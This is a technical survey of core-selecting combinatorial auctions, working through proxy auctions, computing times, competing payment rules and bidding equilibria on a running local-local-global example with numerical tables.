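The auction in Ausubel and Milgrom's *Ascending Proxy Auctions* reaches a core point through bidding, without writing down any bounds. Each bidder reports its values once to a proxy, which may be a computer program, and the proxy bids on its behalf in a series of rounds. In each round, if a bidder is not provisionally winning, its proxy makes the new bid that would be most profitable for the bidder, provided that bid would not lose money. Bids rise in small steps. The auctioneer keeps every bid made so far and selects the combination with the highest total, accepting at most one bid from each bidder. The auction ends when no proxy has a new bid to make.

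In the running example, G's proxy and the two local proxies keep outbidding each other. Whenever G is ahead, both local proxies raise their bids by one step. G stops at 60, and L1 and L2 win at about 30 each. These payments are also in the minimum-revenue core, but the quadratic rule selects a different point.

The auction ends in the reported core because, by the last round, each proxy has made every bid that its bidder would like at least as much as the final outcome. If some coalition could offer the seller more without making its members worse off, the auctioneer would already have those bids and would have accepted them. In Ausubel and Milgrom's broker model, each round corresponds to unemployed workers lowering their wage demands by one unit.

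The argument relies only on each bidder's ranking of the possible deals, so proxies can account for budget limits, whereas the payment bounds above assume transferable value. But when value is transferable, the proxy auction has some drawbacks as a way to compute prices.

The proxy auction can be slow. In a four-bidder example that Day and Raghavan take from Hoffman and colleagues, the plain version needs 3,100 rounds. Starting at the VCG payments cuts this to 800, and larger steps that shrink as the auction goes on bring it down to 15. Constraint generation adjusts the payments once. Since bidders cannot revise what they have told their proxies, Day and Raghavan think the rounds add little beyond "a nice story to explain the process to bidders".

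The proxy auction can also end at payments above the minimum. In 2001, Ausubel and Milgrom described its outcome under straightforward bidding as the core point that minimises the seller's revenue, but their later chapter gives a counterexample. Bidder 1 values item A at 2, bidder 2 values B at 2, and bidder 3 values C at 10. Bidder 4 values A and C together at 8, and B and C together at 8. The first three bidders win. They pay 0, 0 and 8 at one core point, and 2, 2 and 6 at another. At both points, no bidder could pay less without another paying more, yet the seller earns 8 at the first and 10 at the second. With honest reports and small bid increments, the proxy auction ends at the second. Bidder 4 can combine with either bidder 1 or bidder 2, so the proxies of both keep raising their bids until they reach their limit of 2.

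The proxy auction may not reach the VCG outcome even when that outcome is in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom describe an auction of spectrum in two regions, East and West, where VCG would charge bidder 1 nothing for a narrow band covering both. Bidder 3 wins a wide band covering both and pays 20, the most that its rival for that band will offer. Two other bidders each want all the spectrum in one region and would together pay 20. Bidder 3's final payment is enough to beat them, but its bids are lower early in the auction, so bidder 1's proxy has to bid against them too and cannot withdraw those bids later. Constraint generation starts at the VCG payments and stops there because no coalition objects.

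### Running times

Each check in step 4 requires solving the allocation problem, known as winner determination, again. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the auction. Day and Raghavan show that finding a core outcome is NP-hard whenever winner determination is, so a different pricing method would not remove the difficulty.

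Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring Leximin Principle for Fair Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* that constraint generation may also need exponentially many checks in the worst case. The ellipsoid algorithm, an older technique, needs only polynomially many but is slow in practice. They propose a different core-selecting rule, which raises all the winners' payoffs together from zero and freezes each one when a coalition's bound stops it. With w winners, this rule requires solving the allocation problem at most w(w + 1)/2 + 1 times, or 56 times for ten winners. The payments it selects are generally not in the minimum-revenue core.

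In practice, constraint generation usually needs few enough checks to be workable. Day and Raghavan tested it on auctions with up to 128 items and 500 bids. Later researchers have timed it on the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite, a program that generates artificial bids patterned on real markets:

- Prasad and colleagues ran auctions with 64 or 128 items and 250 or 500 bids. Finding the VCG-nearest payments took a geometric mean of 1.7 seconds and 524 seconds at worst. Computing the VCG payments took longer, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a maximum of 609.
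- Cheng and colleagues used 64 items and 1,000 bids. Average times for the quadratic rule, including the VCG payments it starts from, ranged from 2 to 23 seconds across six types of market. That was roughly two to three and a half times as long as VCG alone.
- Bünz, Seuken and Lubin, in *A Faster Core Constraint Generation Algorithm for Combinatorial Auctions*, went up to 256 items and 4,000 bids. Average times ranged from 8 minutes to almost 3 hours, not counting the VCG payments.

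An auctioneer that can run VCG on a given set of bids can therefore usually compute core payments as well. However, run times vary widely around the averages. In the slowest type of market that Bünz and colleagues tested, the standard deviation was four and a half hours, larger than the mean.

Bünz and colleagues shortened the search by deriving stronger bounds from each check. Suppose three bidders win items A, B and C at 10 each, and a loser offers 6 for A and B. The standard method may require the three winners to pay at least 6 in total, and charge them 2 each. Because the loser doesn't want C, the faster method leaves out the third winner and requires the first two to pay at least 6 between them. The search then reaches the final payments of 3, 3 and 0 immediately. Bünz and colleagues also split a coalition into separate bounds when its parts compete with different winners, and they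 keep the suboptimal coalitions that the software finds while searching for the best one. These changes cut the average time to between 24 and 61 per cent of the original, depending on the type of market. Auctioneers often limit how many bids each participant may submit so that they can compute prices in time, and a faster method lets them relax that limit.

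## How each rule divides the same surplus

With bids of 48, 40 and 60, L1 and L2 must pay 60 between them to reach the core, which is 28 more than their VCG payments. The core inequalities do not settle which of them pays the extra 28, or whether the seller should take more still. Marszalec (2016), in *Auctions For Complements*, compares several payment rules on these same bids. Those rules, along with a few others, divide the total of 88 as follows:

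| Rule | L1 pays | L2 pays | Seller gets | L1 keeps | L2 keeps | G gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 20 | 12 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| First-price | 48 | 40 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VCG-nearest | 34 | 26 | 60 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Reference rule, one half | 30 | 30 | 60 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Reference rule, three quarters | 45 | 15 | 60 | 3 | 25 | 0 |
| Reference rule, one quarter | 20 | 40 | 60 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
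| Proportional | 32.73 | 27.27 | 60 | 15.27 | 12.73 | 0 |
| Shapley-nearest | 32 | 28 | 60 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Leximin | 34 | 26 | 60 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Shapley value (outside the core) | 33 | 26.33 | 51.67 | 15 | 13.67 | 7.67 |

Moving from VCG to any rule that raises 60 transfers 28 from the two local bidders to the seller. The seller and G then have a combined surplus of 60 instead of 32, so they no longer gain by leaving, though G gets nothing either way. The seller gets the same amount under each of these rules, but the local bidders have opposing interests in which one applies. The three-quarters reference rule leaves L1 with 11 less than VCG-nearest does, and L2 with 11 more.

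Under the first-price rule, each winner pays its bid for the package it won. Norway sold mobile spectrum this way in 2013. The seller takes the whole reported surplus, so the outcome is always in the reported core. This comparison of rules holds the bids fixed, but bidders who pay what they bid have a reason to bid less.

### Who pays the extra 28

Write b₁ and b₂ for the local bids and g for G's bid. When the local bidders win and neither could have beaten G alone, their VCG payments are g − b₂ and g − b₁. VCG-nearest adds half the shortfall to each:

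p₁ = ½(g + b₁ − b₂) and p₂ = ½(g + b₂ − b₁).

Several other rules work in the same way from a different starting point. The auctioneer chooses reference payments r₁ and r₂, then moves to the closest point in the minimum-revenue core. Bosshard and Seuken (2021), in *Shapley-Based Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, show that in the local-local-global model L1 then pays

p₁ = ½(g + r₁ − r₂),

unless this would charge one of the local bidders more than its bid. Only the gap between the two reference payments matters, not their level. The VCG payments are 8 apart and so are the bids, which is why the nearest-bid rule, one of those that Ausubel and Baranov (2010), in *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information*, examine, also charges 34 and 26. The two rules differ when one local bidder could beat G alone. If L1 bid 100, its VCG payment would still be 20 but L2's would be zero. VCG-nearest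 would then charge 40 and 20, and nearest-bid 60 and 0.

Erdil and Klemperer (2009), in *A New Payment Rule for Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, find the case for using VCG payments as the reference point unclear, and *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* mentions VCG only as one example of a reference point. The usual argument for VCG is that honesty is the best strategy at those payments, so payments close to them should not weaken the incentive to be honest much. But every point in the minimum-revenue core gives the same sum of bidders' maximum gains from misreporting, so that criterion does not favour the point nearest to VCG. Erdil and Klemperer mention experiments simulating real auctions in which core payments were about ten times VCG payments, so choosing a different core point might shift as much as 90 per cent of the total from some winners to others.

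Their alternative, the reference rule, uses reference payments that may depend on anything except the winners' bids. In the running example, they can be shares of G's losing bid:

r₁ = αg and r₂ = (1 − α)g, with α between 0 and 1.

If both local bidders bid at least their reference payments, they pay those amounts. If one bid less, it pays its bid and the other pays the rest of g. With α at one half, each pays 30. With α at three quarters, L1 pays 45 and L2 pays 15. With α at one quarter, the reference payments are 15 for L1 and 45 for L2, but L2 bid only 40, so L2 pays 40 and L1 pays 20.

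The purpose is to stop winners from lowering their payments by bidding less. With α at one half, L1 pays 30 whether it bids 48 or 47, whereas under VCG-nearest it would save half a unit by bidding 47. The protection is incomplete, because with α at one quarter L2 pays exactly what it bids and would save a full unit by bidding one unit less.

Erdil and Klemperer also argue that reference payments can be fairer. Setting them in proportion to the bandwidth or the number of airport slots each bidder wins keeps prices for identical packages as close to equal as the core allows. VCG-nearest instead spreads a shortfall across bidders regardless of how much each one buys. In their example, three bidders each value one unit at 6, and a fourth values all three units at 12. The first three win and pay 4 each. If two of them merge and bid as a single company, the company pays 9 under VCG-nearest and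 the remaining bidder pays 3, so the two together pay 1 more than before. With references proportional to units, the payments would be 8 and 4, the same as before the merger.

The proxy and proportional rules do not use a reference point. *Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (2022) defines the proxy payment as the smaller of bᵢ and a common amount c, where c is the lowest amount that keeps the payments in the core. Here c is 30, so the proxy payments match those of the reference rule with equal shares. Under the proportional rule, every winner pays the same fraction of its bid, here 60/88, or about 68 per cent.

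Bünz, Lubin and Seuken (2022), in *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, put many of these choices into one formula. The auctioneer picks the payments in the minimum-revenue core that minimise

Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)² / wᵢᵃ,

where wᵢ is a weight for winner i and the exponent a strengthens or dampens the effect of the weights. A bidder with a small weight stays closer to its reference payment. VCG-nearest has VCG references and equal weights. In a 2019 spectrum auction, the Canadian government kept the VCG references but weighted each winner by the reserve prices of the items it won, which bidders cannot manipulate. If item A had three times the reserve price of item B in the running example, L1 would bear 21 of the extra 28 and L2 only 7, for payments of 41 and 19.

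An auctioneer who knows something about the bidders can start from higher payments. The VCG formula compares the outcome with one in which bidder i is absent, as if i might value everything at zero. Prasad and colleagues replace the absent bidder with the weakest version of i that is consistent with what the auctioneer knows. Suppose the auctioneer knows that each local bidder values its item at 30 or more. If L1's value were 30, the highest total value would be 70. The others get 40 in the actual allocation, so L1 pays 70 − 40 = 30. By the same calculation, L2 pays 78 − 48 = 30. These payments are already in the core, and honest bidding is still a dominant strategy.

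This is possible because the proof that only VCG payments are truthful assumes that bidders may have no value for the items. When the auctioneer knows less, the starting payments may be too low to be in the core. Prasad and colleagues then choose the cheapest core payments that charge each winner at least its starting payment.

### The Shapley value and the losing bidder

The Shapley value looks like a natural way to split 88 among four participants. Over n participants, it gives i

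Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [W(S with i) − W(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that exclude i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The four players can arrive in 24 orders. G adds value only if the seller has already arrived and at least one local bidder has not. It adds 60 if only the seller has arrived, 12 if the seller and L1 have, and 20 if the seller and L2 have. Each case occurs in 2 of the 24 orders, so G's Shapley value is (60 + 12 + 20)/12 = 7.67.

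L1 adds 48 when it joins the seller alone or the seller and L2, but nothing when it joins the seller and G. It arrives last in 6 of the 24 orders, and then it adds 28. Its Shapley value is therefore 96/12 + 28/4 = 15. The same calculation gives L2 80/12 + 28/4 = 13.67. The seller adds the value that the bidders already present can get from the items, which averages 51.67 over all 24 orders.

This division is outside the core because G gets something even though its marginal contribution is zero. The seller, L1 and L2 get 80.33 together but could make 88 by themselves. The seller and G could also do slightly better by themselves, making 60 instead of 59.33. The Shapley value gives G a share because G can add value in orders where a local bidder has yet to arrive. In the core, G's bid still raises the price, but only the seller benefits.

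Bosshard and Seuken therefore use Shapley payments only as a reference point. They prefer a version that leaves out the seller and treats the items as available to any group of bidders. When both local bids are below g, L1's reference payment is b₁/6 − b₂/3 + g/3, and L2's is the same with b₁ and b₂ swapped. These come to 14.67 and 10.67. The gap is 4 instead of 8, so L1 ends up paying 32 and L2 pays 28. (With the seller included, the final payments are 33.33 and 26.67.)

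The rule is attractive because a winner's payment responds less to its own bid. At these bids, raising L1's bid by one unit raises its payment by a quarter of a unit, compared with half a unit under VCG-nearest. This alone does not determine how the rule performs when bidders act strategically.

### Putting the worst-off winner first

Cheng and colleagues proposed a rule that raises all winners' payoffs together from zero. It follows the leximin principle, which compares core outcomes by their lowest payoff, then by their second lowest, and so on. In the running example, both local payoffs stop rising at 14, so the rule gives the same result as VCG-nearest.

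Minimum-revenue and leximin payments differ in an example from Cheng and colleagues, in which three winners bid 2 each, one for item a, one for b and one for c. One losing bidder offers 2 for a and b together, and another offers 2 for b and c together. The winners of a and b must therefore pay at least 2 between them, and so must the winners of b and c. The minimum-revenue rule charges the winner of b 2 and the others nothing, since b's payment counts toward both bounds. The winners' payoffs are then 2, 0 and 2. Leximin charges each winner 1, so each keeps 1 and the seller receives 3 instead of 2. Under the minimum-revenue rule, the winner of b would also do better by bidding 1 instead of 2, since it would still win and would keep 1.

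Cheng and colleagues compared the two rules in 300 generated auctions with honest bids. VCG-nearest left 32 per cent of winners with nothing, compared with 1.7 per cent under leximin. Leximin lowered the bidders' combined payoff by 15 per cent but raised revenue by only 0.2 per cent, because payoffs were small relative to payments. The loss in combined payoff can be larger, since with ten winners leximin guarantees only a third of the highest combined payoff in the core. It does guarantee each of the ten at least a tenth of that winner's highest core payoff.

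Fairness here means equality among payoffs calculated from bids, so someone who understates their value looks worse off than they are. It also covers only the bidders. (Lubin, Bünz and Seuken (2015), in *New Core-Selecting Payment Rules with Better Fairness and Incentive Properties*, take another approach and score rules with measures based on the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality.)

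### The seller's share

When VCG payments are in the core, VCG-nearest and leximin leave them unchanged, however little the seller receives. In Maniyar's auction of three identical licences, the two buyers pay nothing and keep their full values of 10 and 8. Maniyar asks for the most equal core division, counting the seller as a participant. When the seller is a government, low revenue reduces public funds, not just one trader's profit.

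Maniyar compares divisions by the Lorenz criterion. One division of a fixed total dominates another if, for every k, its k poorest participants together receive at least as much as the other's k poorest. Payoffs of 40, 40 and 20 dominate 50, 30 and 20, because the poorest participant gets 20 in both but the two poorest together get 60 instead of 50. A division that dominates all others also scores at least as high on any welfare measure that adds up participants' gains and never values an extra unit more for someone who already has more.

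Such a division need not exist, since some pairs cannot be ranked. Payoffs of 7, 1 and 2 are better for the poorest participant than 5, 5 and 0, but worse for the two poorest together. Maniyar proves that when buyers are substitutes, the core contains exactly one division that dominates all the rest. The seller gets a common amount σ, and each buyer i gets σ or its marginal contribution mᵢ, whichever is smaller. The common amount solves

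σ + Σ min(σ, mᵢ) = W(N),

where the sum runs over the buyers.

In the licence example, the marginal contributions are 10 and 8, and the total is 18. Neither cap binds, so everyone gets 6, and the buyers pay 4 and 2. Erdil and Klemperer's reference payments would avoid such unequal prices for identical licences. Charging 3 each would raise the same revenue but leave the buyers with unequal gains of 7 and 5, so an auctioneer has to decide whether fairness means equal prices or equal gains.

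The caps matter in another of Maniyar's examples. One buyer values item a at 60, and two others value item b at 40 and 30. The buyers' marginal contributions are 60, 10 and 0. VCG gives the seller 30 and the buyers 60, 10 and 0. The most equal core division gives the seller 45 and the buyers 45, 10 and 0, because the first buyer pays 15 instead of nothing.

The theorem holds because, when buyers are substitutes, the core consists of every division of W(N) in which nobody gets less than zero and no buyer gets more than its marginal contribution. One can therefore start at the VCG payoffs, where every buyer gets its full marginal contribution, and move money from the buyers with the highest payoffs to the seller until no buyer has more than the seller. The seller then has at least an equal share of the total. These transfers don't create a blocking coalition, since any coalition that could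 produce value includes the seller.

The formula fails in the running example because L1 and L2 are not substitutes. It gives σ = 32, with 28 for each local bidder and nothing for G, which is the VCG outcome that the seller and G block. The core still has a most equal division, which gives 60 to the seller and 14 to each local bidder, as VCG-nearest does. Maniyar constructs an auction whose core has no most equal division. The seller and three buyers could receive 4.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 4.5, or 5, 2, 1 and 4. The second division is better for the poorest participant, but the first gives the three poorest more in total, and no core division dominates both.

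Dividing the surplus more equally means giving up truthful bidding, because no truthful rule other than VCG can guarantee core outcomes if buyers might have no value for the items. If an auctioneer applied Maniyar's formula to bids, buyers could gain by greatly understating their values. Suppose the buyer who values a licence at 10 reports 4, while the other honestly reports 8. The reported total is 12, σ is 4, and the first buyer pays nothing. It keeps the full 10, whereas it would have kept 6 by reporting honestly.

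### A bargaining game that reaches the equal division

Maniyar therefore assumes that the participants know one another's values and asks whether bargaining could produce the division. Writing rules that force a chosen result would be easy: the seller could get nothing unless it proposed that exact division. Maniyar rules out such devices by requiring that the rules never mention the target, allow any proposal and never destroy surplus. An efficient allocation is fixed in advance, and only the payments are open. The game then runs as follows:

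1. The seller proposes how to divide the remaining surplus w, asking for z itself.
2. The buyers accept or reject in a fixed order. If they all accept, the game ends.
3. The first buyer to reject keeps its goods and leaves with an exit payoff. The seller makes a new proposal to the remaining buyers about what is left.

Buyer i's exit payoff is the larger of two claims. The capped claim is min(mᵢ, z), the smaller of i's marginal contribution mᵢ and the amount z that the seller asked for. The residual claim is what would remain of w if the seller took z and every other remaining buyer h took min(mₕ, z).

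The licence example shows why both claims are necessary. Suppose the seller asks for only 4, offers the first buyer nothing and the second 14. With only the capped claim, the first buyer would leave with 4. The seller and the second buyer would then share the remaining 14 equally, so the seller would finish with 7, more than its target of 6. The residual claim prevents this by giving the first buyer 18 − 4 − 4 = 10, which leaves 8 to share and only 4 for the seller.

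Asking for too much also fails. If the seller asks for 8 and offers each buyer 5, the residual claim is 2, but the first buyer can use the capped claim to leave with 8. The seller and the second buyer then share the remaining 10, and the seller gets 5. When the seller asks for 6, both claims equal 6, and nobody gains by rejecting the offer.

Maniyar proves that when buyers are substitutes, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the participants these most equal payoffs. In such an equilibrium, each choice is best from that point on, whatever happened earlier. The seller can reach these payoffs through an accepted proposal or after some buyers reject and leave.

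The result depends heavily on the exit payoffs, which use the same marginal contributions that cap the buyers' shares in the formula. Whoever enforces the rules must know those contributions, but an auctioneer usually runs an auction because it doesn't know them. The game therefore suits a negotiation over known values better than a sale in which the seller has to discover them.

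## Theory of bidding when bidders know each other's values

Maniyar's bargaining game assumes that participants know one another's values, as does early theory about bidding under core-selecting rules. In *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, Day and Milgrom (2007) asked how a bidder should respond if it knows what everyone else will report, and found a strategy that works under every core-selecting rule, from first-price to VCG-nearest.

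### Truncation reports

Suppose L1 knows that L2 will bid 40 and G will bid 60. If L1 bids its true value of 48 under VCG-nearest, it pays 34 and keeps 14. Any bid above 20 also wins item A, and no core-selecting rule charges a winner more than its bid, so L1 can keep almost 28 by bidding just over 20.

A bidder interested in several packages can do the same with a truncation report, which lowers its value for every package by the same amount. A bidder who values item A at 48, item B at 30 and the pair at 70 might report 38, 20 and 60. The differences between packages remain accurate, so if the bidder wins anything, it wins a package that it could have won by reporting honestly. The only false part is how much better each package is than nothing. (The term comes from matching markets, where people can shorten their list of acceptable partners without changing its order.)

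Whatever the others report, one of a bidder's best replies is to truncate by its VCG payoff, which is its marginal contribution given its true values and the others' reports. Day and Milgrom prove this in two steps. First, a bidder cannot earn more than its VCG payoff, because a core-selecting rule gives the others at least as much as they could make without that bidder. Second, truncating by this amount earns the full VCG payoff. It lowers the bidder's reports until the best allocation that includes the bidder only ties with the best one that leaves it out. If ties are broken in the bidder's favor, it wins and pays no more than its reduced bid. Otherwise, it can bid slightly more.

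The same limit applies to a bidder who uses false names. Day and Milgrom show that, among auctions that choose the allocation with the highest total bid, the core-selecting ones are exactly those in which a bidder can never earn more than its VCG payoff by using false names. In the earlier licence example, the bidder who won for nothing under VCG by using two false names would have to pay at least $2 billion in total in a core-selecting auction.

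### Equilibria that every rule shares

L1's reply of 20 works only if L2 bids 40. By the same reasoning, L2 would bid 12 if it expected L1 to bid 48. If L1 bids 20 and L2 bids 12, their bids total only 32 and G wins. In equilibrium, their bids must be best replies to each other.

Day and Milgrom find such equilibria at the bidder-optimal core divisions, where no bidder could get more within the core without another getting less. If bidders all truncate their reports by their payoffs in the same one of these divisions, calculated from the true values, their reports are an equilibrium of every core-selecting auction and produce that division.

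In the running example, the local bidders' payments total 60 at every bidder-optimal division. Suppose L1 bids 34, L2 bids 26 and G bids 60. The local bids add up to exactly G's bid, so every core-selecting rule charges L1 and L2 what they bid. L1 loses if it bids less, and still pays at least 34 if it bids more, because L2 cannot pay more than 26. G gains nothing by outbidding them, because it would have to pay 60 for a pair it values at 60. These bids are therefore an equilibrium, as are local bids of 45 and 15, or 20 and 40. The rules that divided the surplus differently at honest bids all give the same result at each of these equilibria, and the seller receives 60.

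Bernheim and Whinston had already found these equilibria for first-price package auctions in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986). They called the strategies "truthful", although the bids are below the bidders' values, because a bidder's bids on two packages differ by as much as its values for them. Day and Milgrom's theorem extends these equilibria from the first-price rule to all core-selecting rules.

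There are many other equilibria. *Nash Equilibria of Sealed-Bid Combinatorial Auctions* (Beck and Ott, 2014) describes all those in which bidders do not randomise, assuming that ties are broken in favour of best replies. In any equilibrium of a core-selecting auction, each winner pays its VCG payment calculated from the bids actually made, because a winner charged more than that could lower its bid and pay less. Every equilibrium of the first-price auction is also an equilibrium of every other core-selecting auction and of VCG itself, with the same outcome.

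Some of these equilibria are bad for the seller. Suppose L1 and L2 bid honestly and G, expecting to lose, bids nothing. Under VCG-nearest, L1 and L2 pay nothing. G would have to pay 88 to win, so it has no reason to change its bid. The outcome is in the reported core but not in the true core, since the seller and G could make 60 together. The first-price rule avoids this problem because L1 and L2 would cut their bids to pay less, and G could then outbid them. Beck and Ott prove that in VCG and every bidder-optimal core-selecting auction, the seller's equilibrium revenue can be anything from zero to W(N).

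Under a minimum-revenue rule, G pays its VCG payment if it wins, so honesty is its dominant strategy. G therefore risks nothing by bidding 60, which could be a reason to dismiss the zero-revenue equilibrium. In VCG, this kind of argument leaves only honest bidding, but Beck and Ott point out that core-selecting auctions generally still have many equilibria after all dominated strategies are removed.

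The first-price auction can also end inefficiently. Suppose L1 and G each bid 48 for the pair, nobody bids for a single item, and the tie goes to G. The total value is then 60 instead of 88. L1 cannot profitably win with a bid for item A alone, because L2 has made no bid for item B to combine with L1's. L2 has the same problem with item B. If L1 used a truncation report, it would also bid 48 for item A alone, since it has no use for item B, and L2 could then win item B for almost nothing. The case for core outcomes therefore depends on bidders choosing truncation reports over other best replies.

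Bidders may also bid above their values. Ott and Beck (2013), in *Incentives for Overbidding in Minimum-Revenue Core-Selecting Auctions*, show that every minimum-revenue rule has equilibria in which bidders overbid for some packages, and that these equilibria can bring the seller more revenue than those with shading. Overbidding is harder to justify if each bidder wants only one package. *Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules* proves that truthful bidding then weakly dominates overbidding in equilibrium, provided a winner can never lower its payment by raising its bid. VCG-nearest meets this condition when there are three or fewer winners, but not always when there are more.

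### The largest gain from misreporting

Day and Raghavan's limit on a bidder's gain from misreporting is its core payment minus its VCG payment, and the bidder can reach this limit by truncation. If the others bid honestly, L1's largest gain under VCG-nearest is therefore 34 − 20 = 14.

Day and Milgrom compare core-selecting rules by these largest gains. They prove that a rule always chooses bidder-optimal divisions exactly when no other core-selecting rule can reduce one bidder's largest gain without increasing another's. When VCG payments are in the core, they are the only bidder-optimal choice, so under a bidder-optimal rule nobody gains by misreporting if the others are honest. Under the first-price rule, a bidder can gain by misreporting when the others are honest, even with a single item.

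Minimum-revenue rules also meet Day and Raghavan's stricter standard, the smallest sum of largest gains. In the four-bidder example in which the proxy auction ended above the minimum, the winners' VCG payments are 0, 0 and 6. Core payments of 0, 0 and 8 give largest gains of 0, 0 and 2, which add up to 2. Payments of 2, 2 and 6 are also bidder-optimal, but they give largest gains of 2, 2 and 0, which add up to 4.

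If the auctioneer knows something about the bidders' values, the lowest total payment may not give the weakest incentive to misreport. Prasad and colleagues give an example in which three winners bid 20 each and have VCG payments of 10 each. VCG-nearest charges them 14, 14 and 13, so the first winner could gain 4 by bidding 10. If the auctioneer knows that the second winner's value is at least 17 and the third's is at least 15, it can charge 11, 17 and 15 instead. The seller then collects 43 rather than 41, and only the first winner can still gain by misreporting, by 1.

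### Small, nearly riskless underbids

To gain the full 14, L1 has to bid almost exactly 20. If L2 then bids 39 instead of 40, or G bids 61, L1 loses item A and a profit of about 14. Erdil and Klemperer therefore doubt that the largest possible gain is a good guide to how people bid.

They are more concerned about small underbids. If L1 bids 47 instead of 48 under VCG-nearest, it saves half a unit. It loses the item only if the lowest winning bid lies between 47 and 48, and then an honest bid would have earned it at most 1. More generally, underbidding by a small ε saves about ε/2 almost every time. It loses at most ε, with a probability roughly proportional to ε, so the expected loss shrinks much faster than the saving as ε gets smaller. Bidders in a complicated auction are also more likely to notice this opportunity than to work out the best misreport.

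Erdil and Klemperer measure a bidder's marginal incentive by how much profit it gains per unit from a very small change in its bid, with the others bidding honestly. The two measures rank the rules differently in the running example:

| Rule | L1's largest gain | L2's largest gain | L1 saves by bidding 47 | L2 saves by bidding 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VCG-nearest | 14 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
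| Reference rule, one half | 10 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference rule, one quarter | 0 | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| First-price | 28 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

The largest gains add up to 28 under all three minimum-revenue rules, but the marginal incentives differ. The marginal incentives add up to 1 under VCG-nearest. Under a reference rule, they add up to 0 if both local bidders bid more than their reference payments, and to 1 if one bids less. So when there is one bidder of each type and neither local bidder could beat G alone, the total marginal incentive under a reference rule is never worse than under VCG-nearest and is sometimes better.

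Erdil and Klemperer prove a version of this result for two items and any number of bidders of each type. If the local bidders' values could be very high, the reference rule in their proof uses a coin toss to choose between two sets of reference payments, and on average it only matches VCG-nearest. To be sure of improving on VCG-nearest, the auctioneer needs some idea of what the winners' values might be. The comparison also depends on adding up incentives across bidders, since a reference rule can give one bidder a stronger incentive to underbid than VCG-nearest would, as L2's entry of 1 in the table shows.

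No core-selecting rule can keep the marginal incentive to shade bids low in every auction. Abhishek and Hajek (2012) prove in *On the Incentive to Deviate in Core Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* that with w winners, there are always bids at which some winner's payment rises at least 1 − 1/w times as fast as its bid. Suppose ten small bidders each bid 1.01 for a different item, and a large bidder offers 10 for all ten. The small bidders must pay at least 10 in total, so at least one of them pays 1 or more. If that bidder had bid 0.91, the small bids would have totalled exactly 10, and each small bidder would have paid its full bid. Raising its bid from 0.91 to 1.01 therefore raises its payment by at least 0.09. With many winners, the incentive to shade can come close to that of a first-price auction.

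### When higher bids lower revenue

Day and Milgrom also claimed that under minimum-revenue rules, the seller's revenue never falls when bids rise. This is an advantage because sellers often make final checks on bidders' qualifications after seeing the bids, and if an extra bid can lower revenue, the seller has a reason to disqualify whoever made it. The claim holds in the running example, where minimum core revenue rises from 48 to 60 as L2's bid rises from 0 to 60 and, unlike VCG revenue, never falls.

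The claim fails in general. Lamy's *Core-selecting package auctions* (2010) proves that with three or more goods, no bidder-optimal core-selecting auction has monotone revenue for all preferences. An example adapted from Erdil and Klemperer shows how a minimum-revenue rule can fail. One bidder offers 2 for item A, another offers 2 for item C, and a package bidder offers 3 for either A and B or B and C. The package bidder wins B and either A or C, and the other two bidders compete for the remaining item. The winner of that item pays 2 and the package bidder pays 2, so the seller collects 4.

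Now a new bidder offers 3 for item B. All three single-item bidders win. To beat the package bidder, the winners of A and B must together pay at least 3, and the winners of B and C must also together pay at least 3. The new bidder's payment of 3 satisfies both bounds, so the other two pay nothing and revenue falls to 3.

In their proof, Day and Milgrom overlook that a higher bid can raise the total value W(N). The bid may also raise what rival coalitions could offer, which pushes revenue up. But if W(N) rises by more than the rival coalitions' values, core payments can leave bidders with more surplus.

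Lamy also finds that revenue is monotone for every bidder-optimal core-selecting auction if there are only two goods or W is submodular. This presumably refers to adding bidders, because revenue can fall with two goods when an existing bidder raises one of its bids. In an example from Erdil and Klemperer, one bidder values item A at 2, item B at 1 and the pair at 3. A second bidder values A at 1, B at 2 and the pair at 3. Each wins its preferred item and pays 1. If the first bidder raises only its bid for A to 3, the second pays nothing and revenue falls from 2 to 1. The VCG payments are in the core before and after the change, so every bidder-optimal rule gives these payments.

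### How much depends on known values

The limit on what a bidder can gain holds for every possible set of rival bids, so it applies even when bidders don't know their rivals' values. If the others bid honestly, the average gain of a bidder who is unsure of the others' values is at most the average difference between its core payment and its VCG payment.

The equilibria depend much more on what bidders know. L1 can safely bid 34 only if it knows that G will bid 60 and L2 will bid 26, and the theory does not predict how the local bidders will split the 60. Erdil and Klemperer question whether an auction would be necessary if everyone knew the highest losing bids in advance. The equilibria also give an auctioneer little help in choosing a payment rule, because bids of 34, 26 and 60 are an equilibrium under the first-price rule, VCG-nearest and VCG, and the seller collects 60 each time. Predicting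 how the rules will differ in practice requires a theory of how far bidders shade their bids when they do not know how low they can safely go.

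## Theory of bidding when values are private

Bidders in most auctions do not know one another's values, so economists assume that each bidder knows its own value and has beliefs about how likely its rivals' possible values are. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each bidder's strategy gives it the highest average payoff, given those beliefs and the other bidders' strategies. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) points out that researchers have rarely been able to derive such equilibria for auctions of several items. Much of the theory therefore deals with the local-local-global model.

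### The reported core and the true core

A core-selecting rule guarantees only that payments are in the reported core. Suppose L1 shades its bid from 48 to 31 and L2 shades from 40 to 23, while G bids its true value of 60. The local bids add up to 54, so G wins both items and pays 54 under VCG-nearest. This outcome is in the reported core because the local bidders offered no more than G paid. But the seller and the local bidders together receive only 54, and they could make 88 by trading with each other, so the outcome is far outside the true core.

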